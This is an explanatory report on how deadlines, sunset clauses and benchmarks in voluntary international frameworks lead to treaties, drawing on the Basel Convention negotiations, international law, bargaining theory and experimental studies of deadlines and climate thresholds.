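# Deadlines, sunset clauses and benchmarks for turning voluntary international frameworks into treaties

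## How voluntary arrangements become treaties

Governments that face a new cross-border problem often begin with a non-binding arrangement, such as a code of conduct, a set of guidelines, a declaration or a regular dialogue. Some stay voluntary permanently. Others are replaced by a treaty, and sometimes the body that created the arrangement sets a date or a condition for the change in advance. Diplomats have attached such dates and conditions to agreements on pollution and weapons, and some now propose them for artificial intelligence.

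It is hard to establish whether the provisions work, because a date might push governments into talks they would otherwise have put off, or it might record a decision the important governments had already made, in which case the treaty would have come anyway.

### From guideline to binding rule

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, not on a title such as "memorandum" or "charter". A voluntary instrument, which lawyers also call "soft law", creates no duty under international law, though governments may follow it closely and copy it into their national rules.

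Before a voluntary framework can become a treaty, an international body has to open treaty talks. Its decision to do so, called the negotiating mandate, sets the scope, rules and timetable of the talks. Under article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many UN bodies decide by consensus instead. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and any participating state can block the decision by objecting. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, without having to vote for it.

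Adopting a treaty text settles its wording but does not bind any state. Governments normally sign the treaty next and ratify it later. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, often after its parliament has approved it. The treaty enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it, and then only for those states. The Vienna Convention calls them "parties" and any other state a "third State". A conference can therefore meet its deadline by adopting a text, but the treaty may take years to get enough ratifications, or the states whose conduct prompted it may never join.

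States that cannot yet agree on specific duties sometimes conclude a framework convention, which contains general duties, and add the specific ones later in separate treaties called protocols. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of the ozone layer* (1987) describes one such pair, the ozone convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, on the substances that deplete the ozone layer. The Assembly appealed to governments to join the convention and, in a separate paragraph, to join the protocol, because a state that joins the convention is not bound by the protocol until it joins that too.

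### The four parts of a conversion clause

A conversion clause is a provision that sets out how a voluntary arrangement is to give way to treaty talks or binding rules. A complete clause specifies a date, a test, a decision-maker and a default outcome, but drafters often leave some of these out.

The date fixes when the next step is due. The test, or benchmark, is the fact on which that step depends, such as an emission level, a scientific finding or a number of incidents. A clause can have either one alone. A body might schedule talks for a given year whatever happens in the meantime, or agree to open them once a scientific panel reports serious harm. If there is a test, somebody must judge whether the facts meet it, and the choice of who judges can make the rest of the clause ineffective. If all members have to agree that emissions have passed a certain level, any one of them can block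 the next step, however precise the number.

The default outcome is what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. The voluntary code may continue, it may lapse, or a fallback rule that the members agreed on beforehand may take effect. If the drafters didn't specify a default, the code continues, and governments that are content with it lose little by waiting. The next section covers how this affects bargaining.

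Dates also cause confusion, because people use "deadline" for provisions with quite different consequences. The wordings in the table are invented.

| Provision | Typical wording | If the date passes and nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for starting talks | "Negotiations shall open by January 2028." | No talks; the voluntary code continues |
| Deadline for finishing talks | "The working group shall submit a treaty text by December 2029." | No text; the code continues, and members decide whether to go on |
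| Review clause | "Members shall reconsider this code every three years." | The code continues unchanged |
| Sunset clause | "This code expires on 31 December 2029 unless members renew it." | The code ends |

Only the sunset clause changes anything by itself. Governments can meet a deadline for starting talks by holding one opening meeting, and they can satisfy a review clause by holding a discussion and deciding to change nothing, although supporters of a treaty tend to present either provision as a promise to conclude one. The provisions can also be combined, as when a negotiating group has an expiry date but the code it was meant to replace does not. If the group fails to agree on a treaty by that date, the talks end and the code stays in place.

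### The Cairo Guidelines and the Basel Convention

The history of hazardous waste regulation includes most of these elements. Stricter rules and public resistance in industrialized countries made disposal expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and some operators began shipping toxic waste to Eastern Europe and developing countries. From 1982, a group of experts under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) drafted the Cairo Guidelines. UNEP's *Environmentally Sound Management of Hazardous Wastes* (1987) presents the guidelines as help for governments developing their own policies, and the secretariat of the Basel Convention, the later treaty, describes them as non-binding.

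In decision 14/30 of 17 June 1987, UNEP's Governing Council, the group of member states that then directed the programme, approved the guidelines. It also authorized UNEP's Executive Director to convene a working group to draw on the guidelines in preparing a global convention on movements of hazardous waste across borders.

The Council addressed its decision to its own Executive Director and did not instruct states to conclude a treaty, or even to attend a conference, though writers sometimes describe the decision as an order to produce a treaty by early 1989. Accounts differ on the wording. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2011), the Council "requested" the Executive Director to convene a diplomatic conference in early 1989 to adopt and sign the convention. Kummer Peiry's *Basel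 Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, an account from her time as the treaty's executive secretary, uses "authorized". UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1988) is vaguer, recording that the official who opened the first session reminded the experts of their tight schedule, since the Council "had in mind" early 1989. The UN General Assembly endorsed the plan that December in equally mild terms, taking note of the decision and welcoming a conference "in 1989".

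Of the four parts, the date is the clearest, since the decision set a deadline that left less than two years to finish the talks. There was no test, because the Council approved the guidelines and opened treaty talks on the same day, without waiting to see whether the guidelines would fail. Responsibility for deciding was divided among the Council, which opened the talks, a conference of states, which would adopt the text, and each government, which would choose whether to ratify it. None of the accounts mentions a default outcome. If the talks had collapsed, the Cairo Guidelines would presumably have stayed as they were and the Council would have had to consider a new date.

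The Basel Convention negotiations nearly collapsed. The working group held an organizational meeting in Budapest in October 1987 and five sessions from February 1988. The draft annexed to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988), from the November session, still has square brackets around disputed wording, including most of the treaty's title. A ministerial meeting in Dakar in January 1989 ended in open disagreement between African and Western states. At the next session, in Luxembourg, the group failed to produce the new draft it had planned, and Kummer Peiry recalls doubts about whether the conference would have an agreed text to consider. The Executive Director then called informal talks at short notice in early March. The working group resumed on 13 March and finished on 17 March. On 22 March, the 116 states at the conference in Basel adopted the convention unanimously.

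Those last weeks are the best evidence that the date mattered. In March, with the conference about to open, negotiators settled issues they had failed to resolve in January. But other factors also favored a treaty. Switzerland and Hungary had jointly proposed it, and Switzerland offered at the 1987 Council meeting to host the conference, according to Myslicki's slides on the negotiations, *From Cairo to Basel*. Press reports of toxic dumping peaked in 1988, after the Council had chosen its date, and the number of states at the sessions rose from 24 at the start to almost 80. This case alone cannot separate the deadline's effect from the effects of the scandal and the two sponsors' determination.

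The negotiators also met the deadline partly by postponing their hardest question, which was whether to ban all movement of hazardous waste across borders. Many developing countries, led by the members of the Organization of African Unity, wanted a complete ban, but industrialized states refused. They compromised on a review clause, suggested by Greenpeace, under which the parties would reconsider a ban at regular intervals. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment to the convention that banned exports of hazardous waste from industrialized countries to all others. The amendment needed separate ratifications and took effect only in December 2019.

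The Council's deadline did not cover the steps after adoption. As the ceremony in Basel opened, the African states announced that they were not prepared to sign because they thought the convention too weak. West Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan put off their decision for the opposite reason. A year later, 53 states and the European Economic Community had signed. The convention needed twenty ratifications and entered into force on 5 May 1992. Drafting under a deadline had taken 21 months, and ratification, which had no deadline, took another 37. Kummer Peiry counts 174 parties by September 2010, which ended the early fear that few states would join, though the United States, which signed in 1990, had still not ratified three decades later.

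### What a clause cannot do in law

All these governments are free to hold back because, under article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that such a state takes on an obligation only by expressly accepting it in writing. A voluntary code with a clause that it "becomes binding in 2030" would therefore bind only states that had separately agreed to be bound. States can consent in advance by ratifying a treaty that lets its members tighten the rules later by vote.

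A state can also accept the smaller duty of negotiating. It must then take part in good faith, which international courts have read to require meaningful talks in which each side is willing to consider changing its position. The state does not normally have to reach agreement, as the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice said in 1931 in a case about a railway between Lithuania and Poland. Nuclear disarmament is the well-known exception. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court read the Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on disarmament talks as a duty to bring them to a result. Thirty years later, the nuclear-armed states have not done so, and the Court's interpretation has made little visible difference.

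Even the smaller duty is difficult to prove. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and in 2013 it asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile was obliged to negotiate an agreement granting Bolivia sovereign access to the sea. Its lawyers could draw on more than a century of diplomatic exchanges. Essex Court Chambers' *Bolivia v Chile* (2018), a note from a set of barristers with members on both sides of the case, lists some of the legal bases that Bolivia put forward: bilateral agreements, Chile's declarations and other unilateral acts, acquiescence (consent that a court infers from silence) and estoppel (a bar on abandoning a position that another state has relied on). In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*, decided on 1 October 2018 by twelve votes to three, the Court found that none of the bases Bolivia put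 forward established an obligation to negotiate.

The decision depended largely on wording. The Court looked for terms showing that the two governments intended to bind themselves, but found expressions of willingness to talk instead. In 1975 the two presidents had signed a joint declaration at Charaña, on the border, resolving to continue their dialogue, and the Court treated it as a political document. Founding texts of international dialogues use much the same language.

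Bolivia also relied on eleven resolutions of the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, to which both countries belong. The Court answered that these resolutions only recommended negotiations, that such resolutions are not binding in themselves, and that Chile had not accepted a legal duty by joining the consensus on some of them.

The same reasoning applies to UN General Assembly resolutions, including the one behind the UN's AI dialogue. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only discuss issues and make recommendations to member states, with a few exceptions such as the budget. A resolution that "calls for" treaty talks by a certain year therefore leaves each government free to stay away, unless it has separately accepted a duty to negotiate, for instance in a treaty. The Assembly can order the UN's own staff to prepare drafts, book rooms and send invitations, much as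 UNEP's Executive Director did after June 1987.

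## What bargaining theory says about deadlines and expiry dates

International law rarely forces a government to conclude a treaty, so a date in a conversion clause can work only by changing what governments gain or lose by waiting. Game theorists study this with simplified models of bargaining, in which each side chooses its best response to what it expects the other to do. Most of these models concern trade, arms control or climate treaties, so applying them to voluntary codes takes extra steps.

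### How the default divides the gains

In John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, two sides can share the value of an agreement, and each has a default, the payoff it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their defaults. If the sides can shift value freely between them, each gets its default plus half of what the agreement adds.

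Suppose that state A wants binding rules on some activity and state B does not. A treaty would be worth a total of 14 to them, and they can divide that sum by adjusting exemptions, funding and other terms. If the treaty talks fail and a voluntary code continues, A gets 4 and B gets 6. The treaty then adds 4 to their combined 10, and each side gains 2. The table shows how the result changes with the default, which is what happens if the talks fail. All the numbers are invented.

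| If the talks fail | Default for A and B | What a treaty adds | Treaty payoff for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary code continues | 4 and 6 | 4 | 6 and 8 |
| The code lapses | 1 and 7 | 6 | 4 and 10 |
| Both sides suffer a penalty | 2 and 2 | 10 | 7 and 7 |

A's payoff from the treaty is half of 14 plus A's default minus B's default, so the division depends only on the gap between the defaults. If the code lapses, the gap in B's favor grows from 2 to 6. A sunset clause would therefore strengthen B, which is happy to have no rules, even if A proposed the clause to put pressure on B. A would get 4 from the treaty, the same as it already got from the voluntary code, and would fall to 1 if the talks failed. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of climate-treaty models, Harstad (2024) also traces a country's bargaining power to how comfortable it is with the default.

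A does best if failure hurts both sides, for example because an unwelcome fallback rule takes effect. But B can make the same calculation when the states draft the clause. It expects 8 if the code continues and 7 with the penalty, so it would refuse the penalty unless A offered something in return. B has a better reason to accept if it fears that the talks might otherwise fail. Suppose that negotiating and ratifying a treaty reduces the two states' combined payoff by 5. They would pursue a treaty that added 10, but not one that added only 4.

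### Why agreement tends to come at the end

Nash's solution has no timetable. Models that add a known last round, and assume that each side knows the other's interests, usually predict immediate agreement, because the sides can work out the terms they would reach in the last round and neither gains by waiting. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) points out that real negotiations often don't reach agreement immediately, and that parties to lawsuits commonly settle just before a deadline.

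A government may delay agreeing to a treaty because it hopes the other side will give in. Fearon (1998) models this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Two states must choose between two versions of a treaty. Both prefer either version to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out until one gives in, which game theorists call a war of attrition, and both lose the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. Once they have a treaty, either can cheat for a short-term gain until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good.

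Governments that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, because they would lose more if cooperation ended. Earlier theorists concluded that a long time horizon makes cooperation more likely. Fearon showed that it also makes bargaining harder, because a government that wins better terms will enjoy them for longer. If the states do not agree at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

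where x − y is the difference in value between the two versions, r is the yearly discount rate (how much less a government values a benefit that comes a year later), and c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly costs of having no treaty. In one of Fearon's examples, the better version is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured against having no treaty, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average delay is then one year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it is two.

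Fearon's model has no negotiating deadline, but adding one shows why agreements bunch at the end. In a second version of the model, each state knows its own yearly cost of having no treaty, which lies between 1 and 2, but not the other's. Getting its preferred version of the treaty is worth 1 a year to each state. Suppose the talks end permanently on a fixed day, and the states draw lots if both give in at the same moment. A state that planned to give in a week before the deadline would do better to wait, because it loses little in the extra week and has an even chance of getting its preferred version if the other state also gives in on the last day.

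With a discount rate of 10 percent and a deadline eighteen months away, neither state gives in before the last day if both follow the same strategy. On that day, a state gives in if its yearly cost is above about 1.28, which happens 72 percent of the time. The talks collapse if both costs are lower, which happens about 8 percent of the time, so the deadline produces a treaty in about 92 percent of cases. Without the deadline, the states would have only a 43 percent chance of agreeing within eighteen months, but they would almost certainly agree eventually.

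In this version of the model, a deadline that really ends the talks changes what states do, but it also rules out an early agreement and adds a risk of permanent failure. The last-minute rush that completed the Basel Convention in March 1989 fits this pattern. However, such a rush is better evidence about a treaty's timing than about whether the treaty would have existed without the deadline.

Governments may also have private deadlines, such as an approaching election. An early offer to compromise then suggests that a government is short of time, which gives it another reason to stay silent. But waiting can help when governments disagree partly because each has information the others lack. They can learn from one another during the talks, and a very early deadline would stop them before they had learned enough.

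### Deadlines that governments can extend

All these effects occur only if the talks really end at the deadline. Suppose A and B face the penalty in the table and have no treaty on the last day. They can accept 2 each now, or extend the talks without losing anything and get 7 each from a treaty a month later. Both prefer to extend. Each can foresee this from the start, so neither has a reason to give in on the last day, and they bargain as if there were no deadline. A harsher penalty does not help, because it also gives both states more reason to extend.

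Harstad found a related problem in climate talks. Countries can be better off if they commit in advance not to negotiate a short-lived agreement, for reasons explained below. But once they have invested in technology, they all gain by negotiating one anyway.

A deadline keeps some force if governments would lose something by extending it, perhaps because the secretariat's budget runs out or ministers have promised a result in public. But a government will concede no more than it would lose from the extension. The deadline's force also depends on whether the negotiating body can extend the talks quietly at a routine meeting or needs a new decision from a higher body.

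The effect of a consensus rule depends on which decision requires consensus. If the talks end unless every state agrees to extend them, a state that is content with the default can end them by objecting. It can also demand a concession for letting them continue, such as a narrower negotiating mandate. In the example where the code lapses, B's threat to end the talks is not entirely believable, because B would give up a treaty worth 10 for a default worth 7. The threat is more believable from a state that expects nothing from the treaty. If the talks instead continue until every state agrees to stop, the deadline has almost no effect.

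Requiring consensus on the text adds another limit, because every state must then get at least as much from the treaty as it would if the talks failed. Suppose a third state, C, would get 5 from the draft treaty and 6 if the talks failed. C will block the draft unless the others offer it better terms, and an approaching deadline puts no pressure on it to settle. Under a two-thirds rule, the others could meet the deadline without C, but the treaty would not bind C.

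### How long the treaty should last

Negotiators can also limit how long the treaty lasts. Fearon considered cases in which the gains from cooperation disappear after a certain time, as when central banks work together to steady a currency. The shorter that time, the sooner states agree on average, because they have less to gain by holding out for better terms. A treaty with an expiry date could therefore be easier to conclude than a permanent one. But if governments expect to renew the treaty unchanged, they have as much reason to fight over the wording as if it were permanent.

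Uncertainty is another reason for a limited term. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modeled states that know they will benefit from cooperation but not how the benefits will be divided. Suppose a treaty will produce benefits worth 10 a year, split either 7 to 3 or 3 to 7, and each state would accept 3 for a few years but not forever. If the terms are permanent, the state getting 3 will eventually want to leave. If the treaty lasts five years, they can see who is doing better and renegotiate, so both can safely sign.

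In Koremenos's model, states are more likely to want a short term and a renegotiation clause when they are more uncertain about how an agreement will divide the gains. This assumes that they can learn from experience. If prices, wars or the weather also affect each state's results, states may learn little about the agreement's own effects during a short term, and renegotiation is worth less. Koremenos's case study is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it.

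Harstad's models give a reason to prefer longer treaties. Countries reduce emissions partly by investing in cleaner technology, but the treaty limits only emissions. If the treaty is short-term, countries invest first and negotiate the next limits afterward. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and countries that foresee it invest less. *Designing Climate Treaties*, Harstad's 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, cites an example from 2008 talks among European countries. Governments seeking concessions argued that nations like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

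Countries may even invest less in technology than they would with no treaty in prospect, because they expect the coming treaty to reduce the damage from climate change and make their own investments less important. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad showed that a series of short agreements can therefore leave every country worse off than no cooperation. This is more likely if there are many countries and if the technology is expensive and lasts a long time.

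A longer treaty reduces the hold-up problem because countries know their limits before they invest. In the simplest version of the model, they invest the right amount until the last period before the next negotiation. But the limits may become outdated if emissions or damage differ from what was expected. The best treaty length is therefore longer when the hold-up problem is worse and shorter when uncertainty is greater. Koremenos also gives uncertainty as the reason for short terms.

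The Belfer Center brief recommends keeping the old limits in force until all parties agree on new ones, instead of letting them expire. Strict limits then serve as the default in the next negotiation, which weakens the position of a country that has failed to invest, because it would struggle to meet them. However, one country can block a change that the others need, so the arrangement works best if the original limits are strict and every party has some reason to revise them.

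### Whether an expiry date brings in more countries

The models above take a treaty's members as given, but countries can also stay out and benefit from what the others do. In economists' standard model, at most three countries will join a climate treaty. In Harstad's version, expressed in simple units, each member cuts its emissions by one unit for every other member, because it takes their interests into account, and the cost to it is half the square of its cut. In a treaty of four, each member cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. A country gains by leaving, because it saves the 4.5 and loses only 3, as each of the remaining three members cuts one unit less. In a treaty of three, the saving and the loss are both 2, so a member gains nothing by leaving.

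*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers an explanation for why many real treaties have so many members. It depends on countries deciding whether to join before the members agree on the treaty's length and emission limits. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others may sign a short treaty and wait for it to return. A short treaty discourages investment, so total emissions are higher, which also hurts the country that stayed out. Knowing this, that country may prefer to join from the beginning, and the members then sign a long treaty.

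The size of the effect varies widely. Under the formulas in Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, a treaty can have up to 21 members if the relative cost of clean technology is 1, but only up to four if it is 2. Both figures assume that a benefit in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same benefit today. A treaty with only two or three members remains possible in both cases. If the treaty's length is fixed before countries decide whether to join, the maximum returns to three.

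Eichner and Kollenbach's reply, which has the same main title, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that the result also depends on clean technology being slow to build. When they added a kind that countries can build within the treaty's last period, countries did not underinvest in it. If this technology is cheap enough, a short treaty is therefore no longer much of a threat, and large treaties become impossible again. They cite estimates that solar and onshore wind capacity takes less than two years to build, compared with 5 to 10 years on average for a large hydroelectric plant.

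Harstad concludes from the original model that members should choose a treaty's length after they know who has joined. A conversion clause that fixes the future treaty's expiry date years in advance would set the length before the membership is known. The advice applies only to treaties in which countries must make slow, expensive investments that the treaty itself does not regulate, so it has little bearing on a treaty that bans a practice governments could stop immediately.

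### Voluntary codes as steps or substitutes

The voluntary code is the default if treaty talks fail, but it can also change what a treaty is worth to governments. Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argue that non-binding or loosely worded agreements are easier to conclude because governments give up less control and can adjust as they learn. Such an agreement may be a step toward binding law, but they also consider it a reasonable choice in its own right. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), argue that powerful states that disagree about who should gain may use non-binding agreements to weaken or compete with binding rules they dislike.

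Fearon's and Koremenos's models suggest how a voluntary code could be a useful step toward a treaty. If governments use the code to exchange data and practice inspections, they will later be able to detect cheating sooner, which makes a treaty easier to enforce. They can also find out who bears the costs before they settle permanent terms.

The Nash example shows how a code can replace a treaty. Suppose a better code gives A 6 and B 7. A treaty worth 14 in total would add only 1, so it is probably not worth negotiating. Neither state has much to complain about, because the code already provides most of the benefit. If the code instead gives A 4 and B 9, the treaty still adds only 1, but A gets less than a third of the total. B then has good reason to support the code and praise its success. An outsider who knew only that the treaty talks had stalled could not tell which of these situations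 had occurred.

The case for staying voluntary is therefore strongest when a code already captures most of the available benefit, or when governments cannot yet detect violations of a binding rule. Harstad's survey also describes models in which less demanding agreements attract more members, and many small cuts can add up to more than a few large ones. Announcing a treaty too early may lead governments to put off improvements, for fear that others will treat them as the new starting point for talks and ask for more. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing early on a base year, so that each government gets credit for what it has already done.

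When states doubt they could enforce an agreement, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign vague commitments for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. These commitments may include framework agreements that set up further talks. By the same reasoning, states that bargain seriously probably already believe they can enforce the result. If international bodies tend to set firm dates in those cases, firm dates will correlate with treaties even if the dates have no effect.

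### What the models leave out

Each state in these models is a single decision-maker with fixed interests, whereas a real delegation needs the support of ministries, companies and often a parliament. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, modeled leaders who face re-election. These leaders tend to sign more ambitious treaties than they otherwise would, but governments may not carry them out in full. A deadline just before an election could therefore produce a signed text more easily than a change in policy.

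The deadline models also have only two sides. In a conference of more than a hundred states, governments form blocs and trade support on one issue for concessions on another, and small delegations may not have the staff to follow every session. Fearon's two states can choose only between two versions of a treaty, but real negotiators can usually find something in between. Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer once states can offer any compromise. In some models they agree at once, while in others they still hold out for a long time.

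Harstad notes that only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, can be compared with the theory. The models of deadlines are also limited as a guide to conversion clauses because the date in them is imposed from outside, whereas the governments that will negotiate a treaty usually choose the date themselves.

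## What experiments and treaty statistics show

The bargaining models predict that agreements will bunch just before a deadline that really ends the talks, and that some talks will collapse there. Researchers have tested parts of this in experiments where volunteers bargain over small sums of money. Others have counted the provisions in treaties and measured how long the negotiations took. An experimenter can change the deadline and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a diplomatic conference, but the volunteers have much less to lose than governments if they fail to agree.

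### Bargaining against the clock

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker ran the best-known experiments, published in 1988 as *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*. Pairs of anonymous players exchanged offers by computer and had a few minutes to divide lottery tickets that determined each player's chance of winning a prize. Many agreements came in the last seconds. This pattern also changed less than other features of the results when the experimenters varied the bargaining conditions.

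Lawsuits show a similar pattern, so the rush before the Basel conference was not unusual. In one sample that Williams described in 1983, the parties settled 70 percent of cases in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of trial.

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 varied the length of the deadline. Its 360 students took a quiz and then, in pairs, played department heads who had to divide a salary budget. They were told that the company used to pay the better performer twice as much as the other, so one player could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. They could send offers and messages freely, but if they ran out of time, both got nothing from the bargaining. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5 percent with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4 percent with 90 seconds and 38.1 percent with 45 seconds.

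In this experiment, a tight deadline mainly reduced the number of agreements. Pairs that did agree settled on similar terms under all the time limits, although an equal split was somewhat less common under the tighter ones. The time limit mattered most when the first proposals were far apart. Even the most hurried pairs made several offers, so slow typing does not explain the failures to agree.

Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. A 1998 review by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne found that people usually conceded more under time pressure. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) studied a simpler game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Players in a hurry rejected about 60 percent of offers, compared with 20 percent for players who had time, but the difference disappeared after they had played several times. Professional diplomats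 may therefore cope better with a deadline than first-time players.

These experiments mostly compare short time limits with longer ones, so they are better evidence on how tight a deadline should be than on whether to have one. The experimenter also enforces the time limit, so the pairs at Bilkent could not extend it, whereas governments can often extend their own deadlines.

### Keeping a deadline secret

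Negotiators may also misjudge whom a deadline hurts. In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, Moore (2004) studied deadlines that end the talks for both sides, even if only one side knows about them. If a seller has to leave in ten minutes, for example, the buyer also has only ten minutes to reach a deal, but will not hurry unless the seller mentions it. Moore found that negotiators expected such deadlines to weaken them and preferred to hide them, but got better results by revealing them.

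Later evidence makes the finding less certain. In *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, the misjudgment disappeared when participants rated a deadline's general influence before estimating the price they would get. In a second study, the researchers induced the misjudgment in some participants before pairs bargained under a tight deadline, but this did not affect how often the talks failed or the final price. *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (Gino and Moore, 2008) supported the original advice, but Moore has since stated that Gino collected and analyzed the data. Harvard University concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies, so the follow-up adds little support.

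Governments already know the date in a negotiating mandate, so Moore's result applies more directly to private deadlines such as elections. The result also assumes that both sides suffer when the talks end, but a state content with the default outcome does not.

### How precisely a danger must be known

Some benchmarks are scientific estimates of where serious harm begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of crossing such a threshold makes people cooperate. Economists usually describe climate talks as a prisoners' dilemma, in which emission cuts would benefit every country but each is tempted to leave them to the others. A known threshold changes this by giving each country a reason to do its share as long as the others do theirs. Groups in the experiment nearly always avoided a known threshold, even if they were unsure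 how much damage crossing it would cause. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that measured how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. Fifty groups of ten people took part. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

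Precision matters because of the rules of the game. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group has bought exactly 150, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15.05. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range, and the player who buys it gains, on average, €15 times that reduction, plus €0.05.

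| Threshold, in chips | Gain to the buyer from one more chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip was worth its price to the buyer only if the range was less than about 16 chips wide, and all groups failed in the conditions with wider ranges. Even in the widest range, a chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, twice what it cost, but the groups failed because most of that benefit went to players other than the buyer.

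Scientists usually narrow down a dangerous threshold gradually, so governments may start with a vague estimate and get better information later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, modelled this in a game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Participants played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended below the threshold, players lost 90 percent of what they had left.

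Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and 90 percent of them contributed that much. Others were told only that it lay between $0 and $240, and 30 percent of them reached $120, the average of the possible thresholds. Two further sets of groups began with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, it had little effect, and 40 percent of groups reached $120. When it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, contributions rose sharply and 70 percent of groups reached $120.

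Each condition had only ten groups, so the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance, although the increase in contributions after the narrower warning was statistically significant. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Split equally, $132 came to $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of $120.

These results support benchmarks based on a danger that scientists can locate precisely, but they do not show that writing an exact number into a clause would create the same incentive. Crossing the threshold in the games causes the loss, whereas crossing it under a conversion clause only starts the next round of diplomacy. A government that dislikes treaties may see that diplomacy as the main drawback of crossing the threshold. An agreed number can still prevent arguments about whether the members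 have met the benchmark.

Interim benchmarks have had a smaller effect. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six had to reach an intermediate threshold halfway through a ten-round game. Contributions rose toward the halfway point, fell sharply after it, and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold than groups with no intermediate one. An interim target may therefore produce its own last-minute rush, followed by a lull.

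### Pledges and reviews

The Paris Agreement on climate change asks governments to announce their own targets and submit them to regular review. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this approach in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Reviewing the pledges affected the targets and pledges that players announced more than the money they contributed. This suggests that a review clause in a voluntary code may produce more ambitious statements without much change in conduct.

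Announcements are also less reliable when the danger is poorly understood. Hurlstone and colleagues report that, across several threshold experiments, players who knew the threshold proposed, pledged and contributed similar amounts. Players who did not know it pledged less than their group needed to reach its proposed target, then contributed less than they had pledged.

But non-binding pledges can help people divide a burden. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which players knew the threshold their contributions had to reach to avoid a loss. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players contribute the maximum and three contribute nothing, which left the first three poorer. When players then chose for themselves, the richer ones went on giving much less. In other groups, players could announce their plans in rounds four and seven.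 The richer players used the announcements to show that they would make up the difference, and these groups were much more likely to avoid the loss.

Reviews may put more pressure on real governments than on anonymous students, since journalists and opposition parties can use a bad result against a minister. But ministers can also blame a predecessor or a weak economy, which no player in these games could do. The experiments isolate the effect of comparing pledges and leave out most of the politics.

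### Expiry and exit clauses in real treaties

Treaty records show what governments choose when much more is at stake. Koremenos, whose model of limited terms appeared in the previous section, assembled a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that most of the agreements were designed to end. According to *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos's book on the sample, just over half of the environmental agreements have a limited duration, compared with more than 80 percent of the economic ones.

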